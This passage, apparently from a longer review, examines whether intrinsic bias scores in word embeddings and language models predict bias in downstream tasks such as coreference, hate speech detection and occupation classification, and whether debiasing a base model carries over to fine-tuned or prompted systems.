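|---|---|---|
| English coreference | Moderate positive correlation for precision and recall | No correlation |
| English hate speech | No correlation | No correlation |
| Spanish hate speech | No correlation | Moderate negative correlation for precision |

In the English hate speech results, two opposite trends in recall cancelled out. Higher WEAT scores were associated with larger recall gaps among embeddings modified by Attract-Repel, but with smaller gaps among those trained on altered text. Even a developer working on one task in one language would therefore need to know how the embeddings had been changed before drawing conclusions from a WEAT score.

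The team had expected coreference to show the clearest link, since both WinoBias and WEAT involve careers. If "she" moves closer to "mechanic", a coreference system can link the two more easily in a sentence. They suggest that fastText behaves less predictably because each word's embedding also depends on every word that shares a string of letters with it.

The choice of embedding method even changed the direction of the precision gap. Before any modification, the English hate speech program built on fastText had ten points higher precision for tweets aimed at men than for tweets aimed at women. With word2vec, it was four points lower for tweets aimed at men. Recall was six points lower for tweets aimed at men with both methods. It is hard to see how a single WEAT score could have predicted both the reversed precision gap and the unchanged recall gap.

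The team concluded that nobody should use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing. Finding a combination of word lists, embedding method and task in which WEAT happens to predict bias may well take more work than testing the application itself. They also argued that if internal scores don't predict bias in tasks with simple embeddings, they are unlikely to do so with larger models. Arzaghi and colleagues are less sure, because hate speech detection with fixed embeddings has little in common with the decisions people now ask language models to make.

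### When both tests use the same words

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two kinds of test had mostly measured different biases. One WEAT test measures whether mathematics lies closer to men and the arts to women, while WinoBias covers occupations such as mechanic and librarian. Embeddings could easily have one of these biases without the other, in which case a low correlation would show only that the researchers had compared two different stereotypes.

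They repeated the English experiments with word lists taken from the downstream tests. For WinoBias, the target words were its stereotypically male and female occupations, and the attribute words were "he" and "him" against "she" and "her". They also varied the strength of the modifications more finely, which gave them 45 sets of embeddings in each setting, more than twice as many as the Edinburgh team had. Their correlations compare ranks instead of raw scores, so they show whether more biased embeddings tend to produce more biased programs, whatever the shape of the curve. The ranges cover the gaps in precision, recall and F1:

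| Embeddings and type of WinoBias sentence | WEAT with WinoBias words | WEAT with standard lists |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec, meaning only | 0.83 to 0.84 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| word2vec, grammar helps | 0.90 to 0.91 | −0.16 to −0.09 |
| fastText, meaning only | 0.91 | −0.12 to −0.08 |
| fastText, grammar helps | 0.88 to 0.89 | −0.22 to −0.17 |

This is the strongest evidence that internal scores sometimes predict bias in tasks. It also removes the apparent difference between word2vec and fastText.

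However, the two columns also differ in how the embeddings were modified. For each column, Katô and Miyao added similar words to the WEAT lists and used the expanded lists to modify the embeddings. For the first column, they moved occupations towards or away from "he" and "she", measured how close the occupations were to those pronouns, and tested whether a coreference program linked the occupations to the pronouns. For the second, they moved words such as "algebra" and "poetry", which may have changed the embeddings of occupations much less. The correlations near zero could mean that WEAT was measuring the wrong words, or that the modifications had little effect on the coreference gap. Running both versions of WEAT on both groups of embeddings would distinguish between these explanations.

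Using the standard lists, Katô and Miyao also failed to reproduce the one encouraging result from the earlier study, the moderate correlation for coreference with word2vec. Their copy of Wikipedia had 3.1 billion words, compared with 440 million in the earlier study, and they converted it all to lower case. If details like these can remove the correlation, it was fragile.

For hate speech, matching the words helped much less. Katô and Miyao chose words typical of hateful tweets, such as "idiot" and "stupid", and words typical of tweets about men or women. If the hateful words lie closer to the male ones, the program should flag more tweets aimed at men, catching more of the hateful ones (higher recall) but also raising more false alarms (lower precision). The correlations had the expected signs but were small. For recall, they were 0.33 with word2vec and 0.21 with fastText; for precision,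 they were −0.11 and −0.14. Only the 0.33 was statistically significant.

They tentatively suggest that because a tweet can contain "idiot" without being hate speech, the word's embedding does little to determine whether the tweet is hateful. In WinoBias, the program has to decide which occupation a pronoun refers to, which is very close to what WEAT measures, so the high correlations are less surprising and less useful. Zhao and colleagues found in 2018 that the bias that is clear on WinoBias almost disappears on ordinary documents, so a WEAT score that predicts the WinoBias gap may still be poor at predicting a program's mistakes on everyday text.

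A high correlation also doesn't mean that zero on one scale is zero on the other. Embeddings with a WEAT score of zero still produced a gap of about 0.1 in F1, or ten points on a scale of 100. To see how this can happen, suppose the gap always equalled

gap = 0.1 + 0.05 × WEAT score

The correlation would be 1, but a developer who reduced the WEAT score to zero would still have a program with a ten-point gap. The remaining bias could come from the coreference program's training text, in which most of the people are male. Katô and Miyao warn against replacing WinoBias with WEAT.

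### Comparing whole language models

A hospital choosing a model would compare models from different developers, not 45 versions of one set of embeddings. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) made this kind of comparison in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. They scored each of 19 public models of the time, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on internal and downstream measures.

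Two of the internal measures were CEAT, which runs WEAT on words in Reddit sentences, and Kurita and colleagues' comparison of word probabilities. The downstream measures were false alarms in two tests of toxic or hateful language, and the toxicity and sentiment of text that the models wrote from Wikipedia-based prompts. These are the correlations for gender. The middle column comes from a follow-up in which the researchers replaced CEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic ones:

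| Downstream measure | CEAT, original words | CEAT, toxic words | Word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, toxicity detection | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| False alarms, hate speech detection | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Toxicity of written text | 0.21 | 0.91 | −0.28 |
| Sentiment of written text | −0.03 | −0.46 | 0.54 |

The increase from 0.21 to 0.91 supports Katô and Miyao's later argument about matching. But Cao and colleagues had taken the toxic words from the toxicity detection dataset, and the correlation with that task rose only to 0.04. These results suggest that matching the vocabulary can help a great deal but is not sufficient. A third internal measure, StereoSet, also correlated poorly with its downstream counterparts, at −0.32 and −0.21 for gender.

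For each model, Cao and colleagues computed a score for each group and then the variance between groups. Like absolute bias in the film study, the variance ignores the direction of a difference, so a hospital couldn't use this kind of correlation, however high, to identify which models would disadvantage men.

The sample was also small. Only 12 of the 19 models were suited to writing text, so the written-text measures had just 12 data points. With 12 points, a correlation must be about 0.58 or more to be significant at the usual 5% level. Katô and Miyao add that none of the 19 models had been debiased, so their bias may not have varied enough to reveal a trend.

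*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2022) compared only five models, all relatives of BERT. The correlations between internal measures and the recall gap on Bias in Bios ranged from −0.80 to 0.47. The researchers describe the negative values as expected, because a higher Bias in Bios score means more bias. But a higher WEAT-type score normally means more bias too, so a negative correlation would suggest that models with more internal bias showed less bias in the task. With five models, such a result could easily be due to chance, since even a correlation of 0.87 would fall just short of significance.

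Their abstract reports "no tangible evidence" that intrinsic bias relates to extrinsic bias, but their conclusion recommends one variant of SEAT because it seems to correlate with at least some downstream measures. Another of their experiments helps reconcile the two statements. They kept BERT fixed, drew 20 random sets of occupations, and computed SEAT scores with different bland sentences, such as "This is the nurse" and "The nurse is here". If the sentences were neutral, the scores would rank the 20 sets in much the same order whichever sentence was used. Instead, some pairs of sentences gave only weakly related scores, and some gave negatively related ones. Scores that change this much with the wording can't consistently match bias measured in a task. The scores agreed better across sentences when the researchers used the embedding of the single word, as the recommended variant does.

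### A measure taken from the task's own data

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, proposed a different internal measure, called *compression*. It measures how easily a classifier can work out gender from a model's embeddings. Imagine telling someone the gender of 1,000 people, coded as female or male. With nothing to help them guess, it takes 1,000 yes-or-no answers, or bits. If a classifier can predict most of the answers from the embeddings, only the surprises cost much, and 250 bits might be enough. The score is the ratio:

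compression = bits needed without the embeddings / bits needed with them

In this example, the score is 1,000 / 250 = 4. The classifier trains on a growing part of the data and predicts the rest at each stage, so embeddings score highest when the classifier can predict gender from them after only a few examples.

Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for occupation prediction on Bias in Bios and for coreference resolution. They repeated the training on several altered versions of each dataset, for example with the gender words deleted or with gender-swapped copies added, and ran each version from ten random starting points. They then calculated how much of the variation in downstream bias each internal measure accounted for:

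| R² with downstream bias | Compression | CEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, F1 gap | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Occupations, total recall gap | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Occupations, total recall gap after retraining the last layer | 0.45 | 0.04 |

For coreference, an R² of 0.82 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.91. But the average scores fall into two clumps. Models trained on the original text, or on text with names removed, had compression of about 2 and F1 gaps of about 7 points. Models trained with gender-swapped copies had compression of about 1.5 and gaps of 2.3 to 2.4 points. A line through two clumps will almost always fit well. The result shows that compression can be used to detect training on gender-swapped text, which is useful, but it is weaker evidence for a steady relationship than the R² suggests.

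For occupations, compression was almost useless at first, and the last row of the table helps to explain why. A fine-tuned system consists of the language model and a final layer that turns its embeddings into an answer, and that layer can hide a bias in the embeddings. Orgad and colleagues froze the language model and trained a new final layer on the original, unbalanced biographies. In a system first trained on a reduced dataset with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, this raised the correlation between recall gaps and the share of women in each occupation from 0.32 to 0.70, close to the ordinary system's original 0.76. In a system first trained on biographies without gender words, the correlation barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.71. The compression scores of these two systems had already differed before the retraining, at 3.57 for the first and 1.70 for the second, whereas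 their CEAT scores were nearly identical.

So the internal score was a better guide to the bias a model could pass on to a new classifier than to the bias of the existing system. The hospital would be affected by the existing system's bias as soon as it started ranking applicants, and by the bias the model could pass on if it later reused the model for another purpose.

Compression also has an advantage over WEAT and CEAT, because Orgad and colleagues computed it on the same biographies and WinoBias sentences that they used for the downstream tests. They suggest this as one reason for its success, which fits the results on matched words. But this approach requires task data labelled by gender, and a developer who has those data already has much of what a downstream test needs. This removes part of the appeal of internal measures. Extractable gender is also not always bias. If a biography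 says "she", an embedding that reveals the person's gender is accurate, and the harm depends on whether the system uses that information when it shouldn't.

### Across models or across occupations?

Studies so far have used different kinds of data points to correlate internal scores with bias in tasks. Cao and colleagues used one point per model. The Edinburgh team, Katô and Miyao, and Orgad and colleagues used one point per modified version of the same embeddings or model. Other researchers used a single model, with one point per occupation. These correlations measure different relationships, and one can be high while another is zero or negative.

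Here is an invented example with three models. The internal score shows how strongly a model links an occupation to women, and the task score shows how many points women gain over equally qualified men:

| Model | Score | Nurse | Librarian | Teacher | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Internal | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A | Task | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B | Internal | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B | Task | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
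| C | Internal | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | Task | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Within each model, the correlation between internal scores and task bias across occupations is 1. If the hospital already uses model A, it can tell from the internal scores that men applying for nursing posts will lose the most. Across the models' averages, the correlation is −1, so a hospital that picked the model with the lowest internal score would get A, which has the largest bias in the task.

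Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, found a milder split of this kind in real data. They trained a small language model on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and saved copies along the way, so they could watch its bias develop. Their internal measure was the position of each of 54 occupations along a line from female to male in the model's embeddings. For the downstream measure, they used sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" and compared each with the same sentence about a man and about a woman:

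bias(janitor) = average of (similarity to the "man" sentence − similarity to the "woman" sentence)

At the end of training, after 40 passes through the text, bias in the embeddings and bias in the sentence task had a correlation of about 0.60 across occupations. The model placed "nurse" and "receptionist" towards the female end on both measures and "engineer" towards the male end. But the average bias in the sentence task settled at around 0.3 during the first pass, while the average bias in the embeddings kept growing and levelled off only in the last 20 passes. The embeddings therefore gave a fair idea of which occupations the model stereotyped, but using them to judge whether it was becoming more biased would have been misleading.

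The 0.60 correlation is only tentative evidence about bias in tasks. To keep the results easy to interpret, van der Wal and colleagues measured similarity as the cosine between the model's own internal states for the two sentences, rather than training a system to judge it. By a strict definition, that is a second intrinsic measure, so the correlation mostly shows that bias in the model's first layer of embeddings carries through to its later states. A hospital's ranking tool would add at least one more step after those states.

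Abdullah X (2026), in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, computed both kinds of correlation for eight current models, but for social class rather than gender. In one test, the models guessed from a Chilean surname what sort of university or school a person had attended, by spreading 100 points over the options. In the other, they scored applicants for jobs, fellowships, university places and legal aid, with the same evidence under different surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave high-status options 62 more points for upper-class surnames than for common ones, yet the surname made practically no difference to its decisions.

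Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, but with only eight points the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Across 80 combinations of a model and a pair of surnames, the correlation was 0.07. This estimate is more precise and makes a strong link unlikely, at least for these decisions. But most of the models hardly used the surnames, so there was little bias in the decisions for the associations to predict. The associations were also measured with prompts, not from the models' embeddings or word probabilities.

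A similar test gave the opposite result. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Bai and colleagues' version of the Implicit Association Test, in which a language model answers in words. Its scores correlated strongly with embedding-based measures and predicted the models' decisions. Arzaghi and colleagues also cite studies that found a closer link between internal scores and bias in tasks for prompted models and summarisation than others had found after fine-tuning.

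### What "do not correlate" can establish

The Edinburgh team found no correlation that held reliably across tasks, languages and embedding methods, which is a narrower finding than their title suggests. A few clear exceptions are enough to refute a general rule, and they found many. A developer therefore can't infer from a low WEAT score that an application will be fair, and a paper that reports only a fall in WEAT hasn't shown that its method makes any application fairer. Katô and Miyao's correlations of 0.9 don't justify that inference, since they hold for one task and one set of words.

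It doesn't follow that bias inside a model has no effect on tasks. One reason is noise. If a measure gives different results each time, it can't correlate strongly with anything, even when the things being measured are closely linked. Statisticians express this with a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the correlation a measure would have with a repeat of itself. If it is 0.5 for the internal measure and 0.7 for the task, even a perfect link between them would produce a correlation of only about 0.59. Both measures could plausibly have low reliability. Delobelle and colleagues' bland sentences show how unsteady SEAT can be. For downstream tasks, Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 complete five prompts a hundred times each at two settings of "temperature", which controls how randomly a model picks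 its words. The same model's share of completions rated negative rose from 4.6% at the lower setting to 15.6% at the higher one.

Correlations also can't establish or rule out that one kind of bias causes the other. Testing that requires changing the inside of a model and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Van der Wal and colleagues did this by repeatedly removing gender information from their model's embeddings. After three rounds, bias in the sentence task had fallen considerably, and the model predicted words almost as well as before. So the embeddings contributed to bias in the task, even though the model's two averages had stopped moving together early in training.

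Even then, the two measures changed differently. The first round of removal sharply reduced the female lean of occupations such as "nurse" in the embeddings and slightly increased the male lean of occupations such as "engineer". In the sentence task, mainly the male lean shrank. Van der Wal and colleagues say they have no satisfying explanation for the difference.

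## Does removing bias from the model remove it from the task?

Van der Wal and colleagues removed gender information from a model that they never adapted to a task such as ranking applicants. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment on fine-tuned systems and named the idea behind it the *bias transfer hypothesis*. It holds that the stereotypes a model learns in pre-training carry over into the systems adapted from it and cause task-specific harm there. If this is right, removing bias from one widely used model would make every product built on it fairer. Otherwise, developers have to find and fix the bias in their own systems.

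A correlation between bias in the model and bias in the task doesn't show that one causes the other. Steed and colleagues found that occupations with a stronger internal link to "she" also tended to have higher recall for women, relative to men, after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.43). The internal link might cause the difference in recall. But most nurses are women, and both the pre-training text and the fine-tuning data reflect that, so the two scores could rise together even if fine-tuning erased everything the model had learned before. A better test is to change the model, fine-tune it on the same data, and measure the task again. Any change in the task score must then come from the change to the model.

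### Changing RoBERTa before fine-tuning

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, to predict people's occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies without pronouns. They measured internal bias with Kurita and colleagues' method, which compares the probabilities of "she" and "he". They measured downstream bias by dividing women's recall by men's in each of the 28 occupations.

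Before fine-tuning, they altered the model in several ways. They applied SentDebias, which subtracts the gender direction from the embeddings, at up to 50 times its standard strength. They added random noise to the embeddings. They also replaced all of the model's weights with random numbers, which erased its pre-training.

The same occupations stayed biased after debiasing. Across occupations, the recall ratios after the strongest debiasing correlated at 0.96 with the original ratios. With random weights, the correlation was 0.93, even though the internal scores were unrelated to the original model's. The sizes of the gaps also barely changed. At every strength of debiasing, the classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the surgeon was male rather than female.

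The classifier with random weights gives the clearest result, because it couldn't have inherited a stereotype from pre-training and so must have learned its gaps from the biographies. It was also less accurate than the pre-trained one, at 80.4% compared with 86.3%, so the two classifiers differed in more than their exposure to stereotypes.

A regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant, supported the same conclusion. Across the versions of the pre-trained model, a ten-percentage-point higher share of women in an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% higher recall ratio. Reducing the model's internal bias towards "she" by as much as debiasing had reduced it for nurses was associated with a ratio only 0.5% higher, whereas the hypothesis predicts a lower one.

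The paper's claim that the fine-tuning data explain almost all of the downstream bias on this task is too strong. For the unmodified model, the regression accounted for half of the variation. The share of women in the biographies also resembles their share in the pre-training text and in the real workforce, so a regression can't fully separate these influences.

### Two sources of the same bias

Steed and colleagues found that balancing the biographies barely changed the gaps, though it should help if the biographies cause them. They dropped biographies until each occupation had as many women as men, and the resulting gaps had a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones. They suggest that balancing changes how often women appear but not what the biographies say about them.

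Their second task points to a further explanation. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages and measured how often harmless comments that mentioned a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim", set off false alarms. They removed pre-training, removed every comment that mentioned these groups from the fine-tuning data, or did both. The table gives the correlation, across 50 group terms, with the ordinary classifier's bias:

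| | Mentions kept | Mentions removed |
|---|---|---|
| With pre-training | 1 (ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
| Without pre-training | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Removing either source left much of the pattern in place, and only removing both got rid of it. The pre-trained classifier could learn from web text that "gay" often appears in insults, and the classifier without pre-training could learn this from a few comments in the fine-tuning data. Without pre-training, the classifier was right only 67.4% of the time, compared with 94.3% with it, so part of the change may be due to the classifier having learned little overall. The terms cover religion, race and sexuality as well as gender.

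Even so, the table shows how an experiment that removes only one source of bias can mislead. Suppose the hospital's model links "nurse" with "she", and the old hiring decisions also favour women as nurses. Debiasing the model alone may change nothing, because it can learn the same preference again from the decisions, and correcting the decisions alone may change nothing, because the model already has the preference. Someone who tried only one of these could wrongly conclude that the source they had removed was harmless. Jentzsch and Turan's evidence that bias in their film-review classifiers came from pre-training is similarly incomplete, because they deleted gender words from the reviews but didn't train a classifier without pre-training for comparison.

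### Had the debiasing worked in the first place?

An experiment that finds no change in the task after removing bias from a model is valid only if the bias was actually removed. In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) doubt that it was. They tested three methods on two models, BERT-large and ALBERT-large. The first, counterfactual data augmentation, trains the model on text with gender-swapped copies added. The second, Context-debias, retrains the model so that its vectors for words such as "nurse" are at right angles to its vectors for gender words. The third, SentDebias, is the method Steed and colleagues had used.

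On BERT-large, two internal measures of bias gave opposite results for two debiasing methods. When bias was measured with a version of SEAT that uses single words, Context-debias greatly reduced it and SentDebias made it worse. When it was measured with Kurita and colleagues' word probabilities, SentDebias greatly reduced it and Context-debias made it worse. Steed and colleagues used word probabilities to confirm that SentDebias had worked. If they had used SEAT, they might have concluded that it had failed.

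Tokpo and colleagues argue that word probabilities are a poor check on SentDebias. The method adjusts the embeddings after the model has computed them, so it evens out the probabilities of "she" and "he" without changing the link to "nurse" inside the model. But when they reversed the test and predicted the occupation from the pronoun, SentDebias still had the lowest bias score, which only partly supports their objection. The objection also doesn't apply to Steed and colleagues' classifier with random weights, because it had no pre-trained stereotypes.

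To look for hidden bias, Tokpo and colleagues trained a classifier to tell embeddings of words such as "she" and "woman" from embeddings of words such as "he" and "man". They then gave it embeddings of words such as "nurse" and "engineer", taken from sentences without any gender words. If the classifier sorted these by stereotype, the embeddings still contained gender information. The debiased models retained a significant amount of it, as Gonen and Goldberg had found for simpler embeddings. When the models were fine-tuned on Bias in Bios and on a toxicity task, none of the three debiasing methods consistently reduced downstream bias on its own. Tokpo and colleagues recommend combining such methods with measures aimed at the task itself.

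In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) studied what happens during fine-tuning by comparing seven BERT-type models with versions debiased by three methods. Their downstream tests were Bias in Bios, a test of sentence similarity, and a test of *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "The accountant ate a bagel" neither supports nor contradicts "The woman ate a bagel", so a system that labels the pair a contradiction is relying on a stereotype.

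Internal scores were only weakly related to bias on these tasks, and the debiased models gradually relearned social biases during fine-tuning. Kaneko and colleagues trace this to the texts and labels in the task data. The texts may, for example, describe women's work as "supportive" more often than men's. The labels record the decisions of past recruiters, who may have turned down equally good men. Deleting pronouns from the hospital's old applications would leave both sources of bias in place.

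### Debiasing that did carry over

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while reducing its bias, then discarded the final layer and fine-tuned the rest on a second dataset without debiasing. For gender, the first stage used *adversarial debiasing*, which trains a second classifier to predict the person's gender from the embeddings while training the model to make those predictions fail.

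They needed two comparisons, because an extra round of training can change bias by itself. One was ordinary fine-tuning on the second dataset alone. The other was the same two-stage training without debiasing. These are their results for gender, where lower is better:

| Training | WinoBias gap (F1 points) | Recall gap, Bias in Bios (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Second dataset only | 8.04 | 13.83 |
| Both stages, no debiasing | 10.54 | 12.59 |
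| Both stages, debiasing in the first | 9.27 | 11.99 |

For WinoBias, the model was trained first to name occupations from biographies and then to resolve coreference. Training on biographies increased the gap by 2.5 points, and debiasing undid only about half of that increase, so the result was still worse than skipping the first stage. For the recall gap, each stage used half of the biographies. The gap fell by 1.84 points, but 1.24 points came from the extra training. Debiasing contributed only 0.6, which is close to the variation between runs. Debiasing during the second stage instead reduced the gap to 9.61.

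The paper's optimistic conclusion rests mainly on hate speech detection, where the first of two training stages discouraged the model from relying on words for groups, such as "Muslim". On a set of template sentences, the measure of uneven false alarms fell from 20.01 to 12.23 for one dataset and from 11.51 to 6.86 for another. But two-stage training without debiasing achieved most of this improvement, lowering the scores to 14.00 and 8.26.

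For gender, the studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Steed and colleagues found almost no effect on fine-tuned classifiers, and Jin and colleagues found a small one. The remaining difference probably comes from what each team changed. Steed and colleagues used SentDebias, which removes a direction from the embeddings without reference to any task. Jin and colleagues trained the whole model to do a task without using gender, and the effect on a second task was clearest when that task was much like the first.

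How much debiasing helps also depends on the task. Debiased embeddings helped much more in Zhao and colleagues' WinoBias tests than SentDebias did on biographies. The WinoBias tests depend directly on the link between occupations and pronouns, while biographies contain many other clues to gender.

### Prompting leaves the weights alone

These experiments all involve fine-tuning. Prompting has no second round of training that could overwrite a stereotype or teach it again. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) argues that the earlier results therefore shouldn't reassure anyone who prompts a model.

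They tested four open models from 2023 and 2024 on WinoBias, using sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun referring to one of them. For the internal measure, they compared the probabilities the model gave to each occupation being the one the pronoun refers to. For the downstream measure, they asked the model which occupation the pronoun refers to as a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples. Both measures used the same score. If a model chooses "mechanic" in 70% of sentences with "he" and 30% of sentences with "she", the score for "mechanic" is 40 points. The model's overall bias is the average absolute score over 40 occupations.

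Across the occupations, the internal and prompted scores had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. The overall bias often changed much more than this suggests:

| Model | Internal | Prompted, no examples | Prompted, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9% | 27.8% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0% | 9.9% | 11.2% |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5% | 28.2% | 27.1% |

(The table omits Mistral 7B because the paper prints the same figures for it as for Llama 3 8B in the condition without examples.)

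Prompting cut Llama 3 70B's bias from 22% to 10%, but the correlation is high because the most stereotyped occupations remained the most stereotyped. A hospital could therefore use the internal score to decide which posts to check, but it would badly overestimate the problem if it used the score as a measure of the bias that remains after prompting. The internal scores are also an imperfect guide to choosing a model. Llama 3 8B had clearly more internal bias than Falcon 40B, but slightly less once prompted.

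Using the same sentences and score for the internal measure and the task removes the mismatch that affected earlier correlations. But it also makes them nearly the same test, because in both the model decides which of two people a pronoun refers to. The result shows that a stereotype persists when the question is asked differently, but not that the link between "nurse" and "she" predicts how a prompted model would score job applications, which is a very different task.

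Sivakumar and colleagues say they make no causal claim, yet they recommend fairer pre-trained models as the most direct way to prevent the bias. Their main experiments don't test this recommendation, because the researchers changed the prompts and not the models. However, they adjusted a few attention heads (the parts of a model that determine how much each word draws on the others) in an early look at the mechanism, and this partly reduced the bias.

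They also compared two models before and after instruction tuning, the general fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. The internal patterns before and after tuning had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Overall bias fell from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral 7B and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon 40B. So fine-tuning doesn't necessarily replace a model's stereotypes. It may do so mainly when the new data contain a lot about the same groups and occupations, as thousands of biographies do.

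### Changing the prompt instead of the model

A developer who can't change the weights can still try to reduce bias through the prompt. Sivakumar and colleagues tested several such methods on Llama 3 8B. Two published self-correction methods, which have the model explain or reconsider its answer, slightly raised its bias, from 27.8% to between 28.5% and 29.6%. Asking the question first with neutral placeholders and then with the original words reduced bias to 5.7%, but also lowered the share of correct answers from 94.9% to 90.3%.

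They also added statements to the prompt that contradict the stereotypes, for example that most drummers are women. This reduced the bias to 9.3% and made the correlation with the internal scores negative (−0.47). Irrelevant statements such as "all people are alive" had almost no effect, so the content of the statements seems to matter.

The bias in the task fell by two thirds or more, although the model weights stayed the same. This is causal evidence that a stereotype inside a model doesn't determine the behaviour of every system that uses it, even if the two are correlated. But the remedies worked better in some models than in others. With the placeholder method, the correlation with internal bias fell to 0.69 in Llama 3 8B but stayed at 0.88 or higher in the other three models. A negative correlation is also a sign of unfairness, because it means that some stereotypes have been reversed.

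### Unlearning stereotypes before a credit decision

The unlearning study by Arzaghi and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a fairer model makes fairer decisions. They trained three open models from 2024 (Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3) on questions such as "Who are wealthy?". The training made the stereotyped answer less likely and the other answer more likely. It also penalised any difference between the two probabilities, since the models could otherwise end up with the opposite stereotype. A further penalty kept their answers to unrelated questions close to the originals.

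By the internal measure, debiasing worked very well. In questions about poverty, Llama-3.1 originally gave "women" a probability of 0.78 and "men" 0.22, a difference of 0.56. Debiasing reduced that difference by almost 90%, to 0.059. The model's ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed.

The researchers then used the models to predict employment, income and credit risk from records rewritten as sentences ("sex is male. age is 27"). When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1 for these tasks, the gap in equalized odds fell only slightly, from 0.275 to 0.265 for employment and from 0.300 to 0.280 for income. For credit risk, it rose from 0.130 to 0.240, but that dataset is small and its results vary a lot.

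Unlearning improved fairness in 23 of 27 comparisons for fine-tuned models, across three models, three datasets and three measures of fairness. A 2026 revision of the paper reports significance tests that count how many comparisons improved, regardless of the size of the improvement. The improvement was significant for equalized odds and demographic parity (p = 0.019 for both) but not for the gap in accuracy (p = 0.089). The evidence supports a real but mostly small effect, and the revision acknowledges that the results don't establish a direct relationship between the internal score and fairness in the task.

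The largest gains came from combining unlearning with gender-swapped copies of the task data. These are the gaps in demographic parity for employment when Llama-3.1 supplied fixed embeddings to a simple classifier:

| Task data | Original model | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.084 | 0.071 |
| With gender-swapped copies | 0.080 | 0.014 |

Neither change did much alone, but together they removed most of the gap. The other two models showed the same pattern. This resembles the toxicity results, where the bias persisted until both of its sources were gone. The paper's headline improvement in demographic parity, up to 82%, comes from the second row of this table, so it depends on both the swapped data and unlearning.

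The pattern did not recur for income, where both changes together reduced Llama-3.1's gap only from 0.302 to 0.288. As with Bias in Bios, a gap of zero may be the wrong target on this measure.

### A 2026 method judged by both kinds of score

Researchers who propose a debiasing method now sometimes report downstream scores alongside internal ones, which shows whether an internal improvement carries over to the task. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) is one example. Ordinary augmentation swaps the gender words in a sentence, which can produce stilted text. The paper's method uses a larger model to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, discards the 30% whose meaning is most uncertain under the target model, and trains the target model on the rest.

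The internal scores below are percentages of stereotyped choices, with 50 as the ideal. The last column shows how often the model prefers a meaningful word to a meaningless one:

| Model and training | StereoSet bias | CrowS-Pairs bias | Meaningful choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unmodified | 59.95 | 58.01 | 79.87 |
| BERT, ordinary swaps | 58.55 | 54.96 | 68.41 |
| BERT, rewritten swaps | 57.75 | 53.43 | 78.67 |
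| GPT-2, unmodified | 63.17 | 51.52 | 77.46 |
| GPT-2, ordinary swaps | 57.34 | 50.01 | 69.61 |
| GPT-2, rewritten swaps | 56.13 | 50.76 | 75.25 |

The rewritten sentences lowered bias a little more than ordinary swaps in three of the four comparisons, and they did much less damage to the models' language ability. An older method in the same comparison brought BERT's StereoSet score to 49.16, which is almost perfect. But the last column shows that the resulting model rated meaningful words as more likely than meaningless ones only 50.25% of the time, barely better than chance.

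Parihar and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on three tasks: Bias in Bios, sentence similarity and natural language inference. The rewritten sentences led to less downstream bias than ordinary swaps in one of the six cases, BERT on sentence similarity. In the other five, the two methods did about equally well. The small advantage that the rewritten sentences had in reducing internal bias mostly disappeared in the downstream tasks.

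The paper describes this as evidence that the method is robust on downstream measures. But matching ordinary swaps only matters if ordinary swaps reduce bias, and the discussion of these results doesn't compare either method with the unmodified model. A developer deciding whether to debias at all would need that comparison.

### When is it worth changing the base model?

A lower internal bias score is a weak reason to expect fairer results from a system fine-tuned on its own data. The hospital would do better to start by correcting its data on past hiring decisions. It could then train both the original and the debiased model on the old and the corrected data, and compare the rankings from the four versions. Switching to the debiased model is justified if its rankings are fairer than the original model's when both use the corrected data. Testing the debiased model only with the old data could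 miss a benefit that appears once the data improve.

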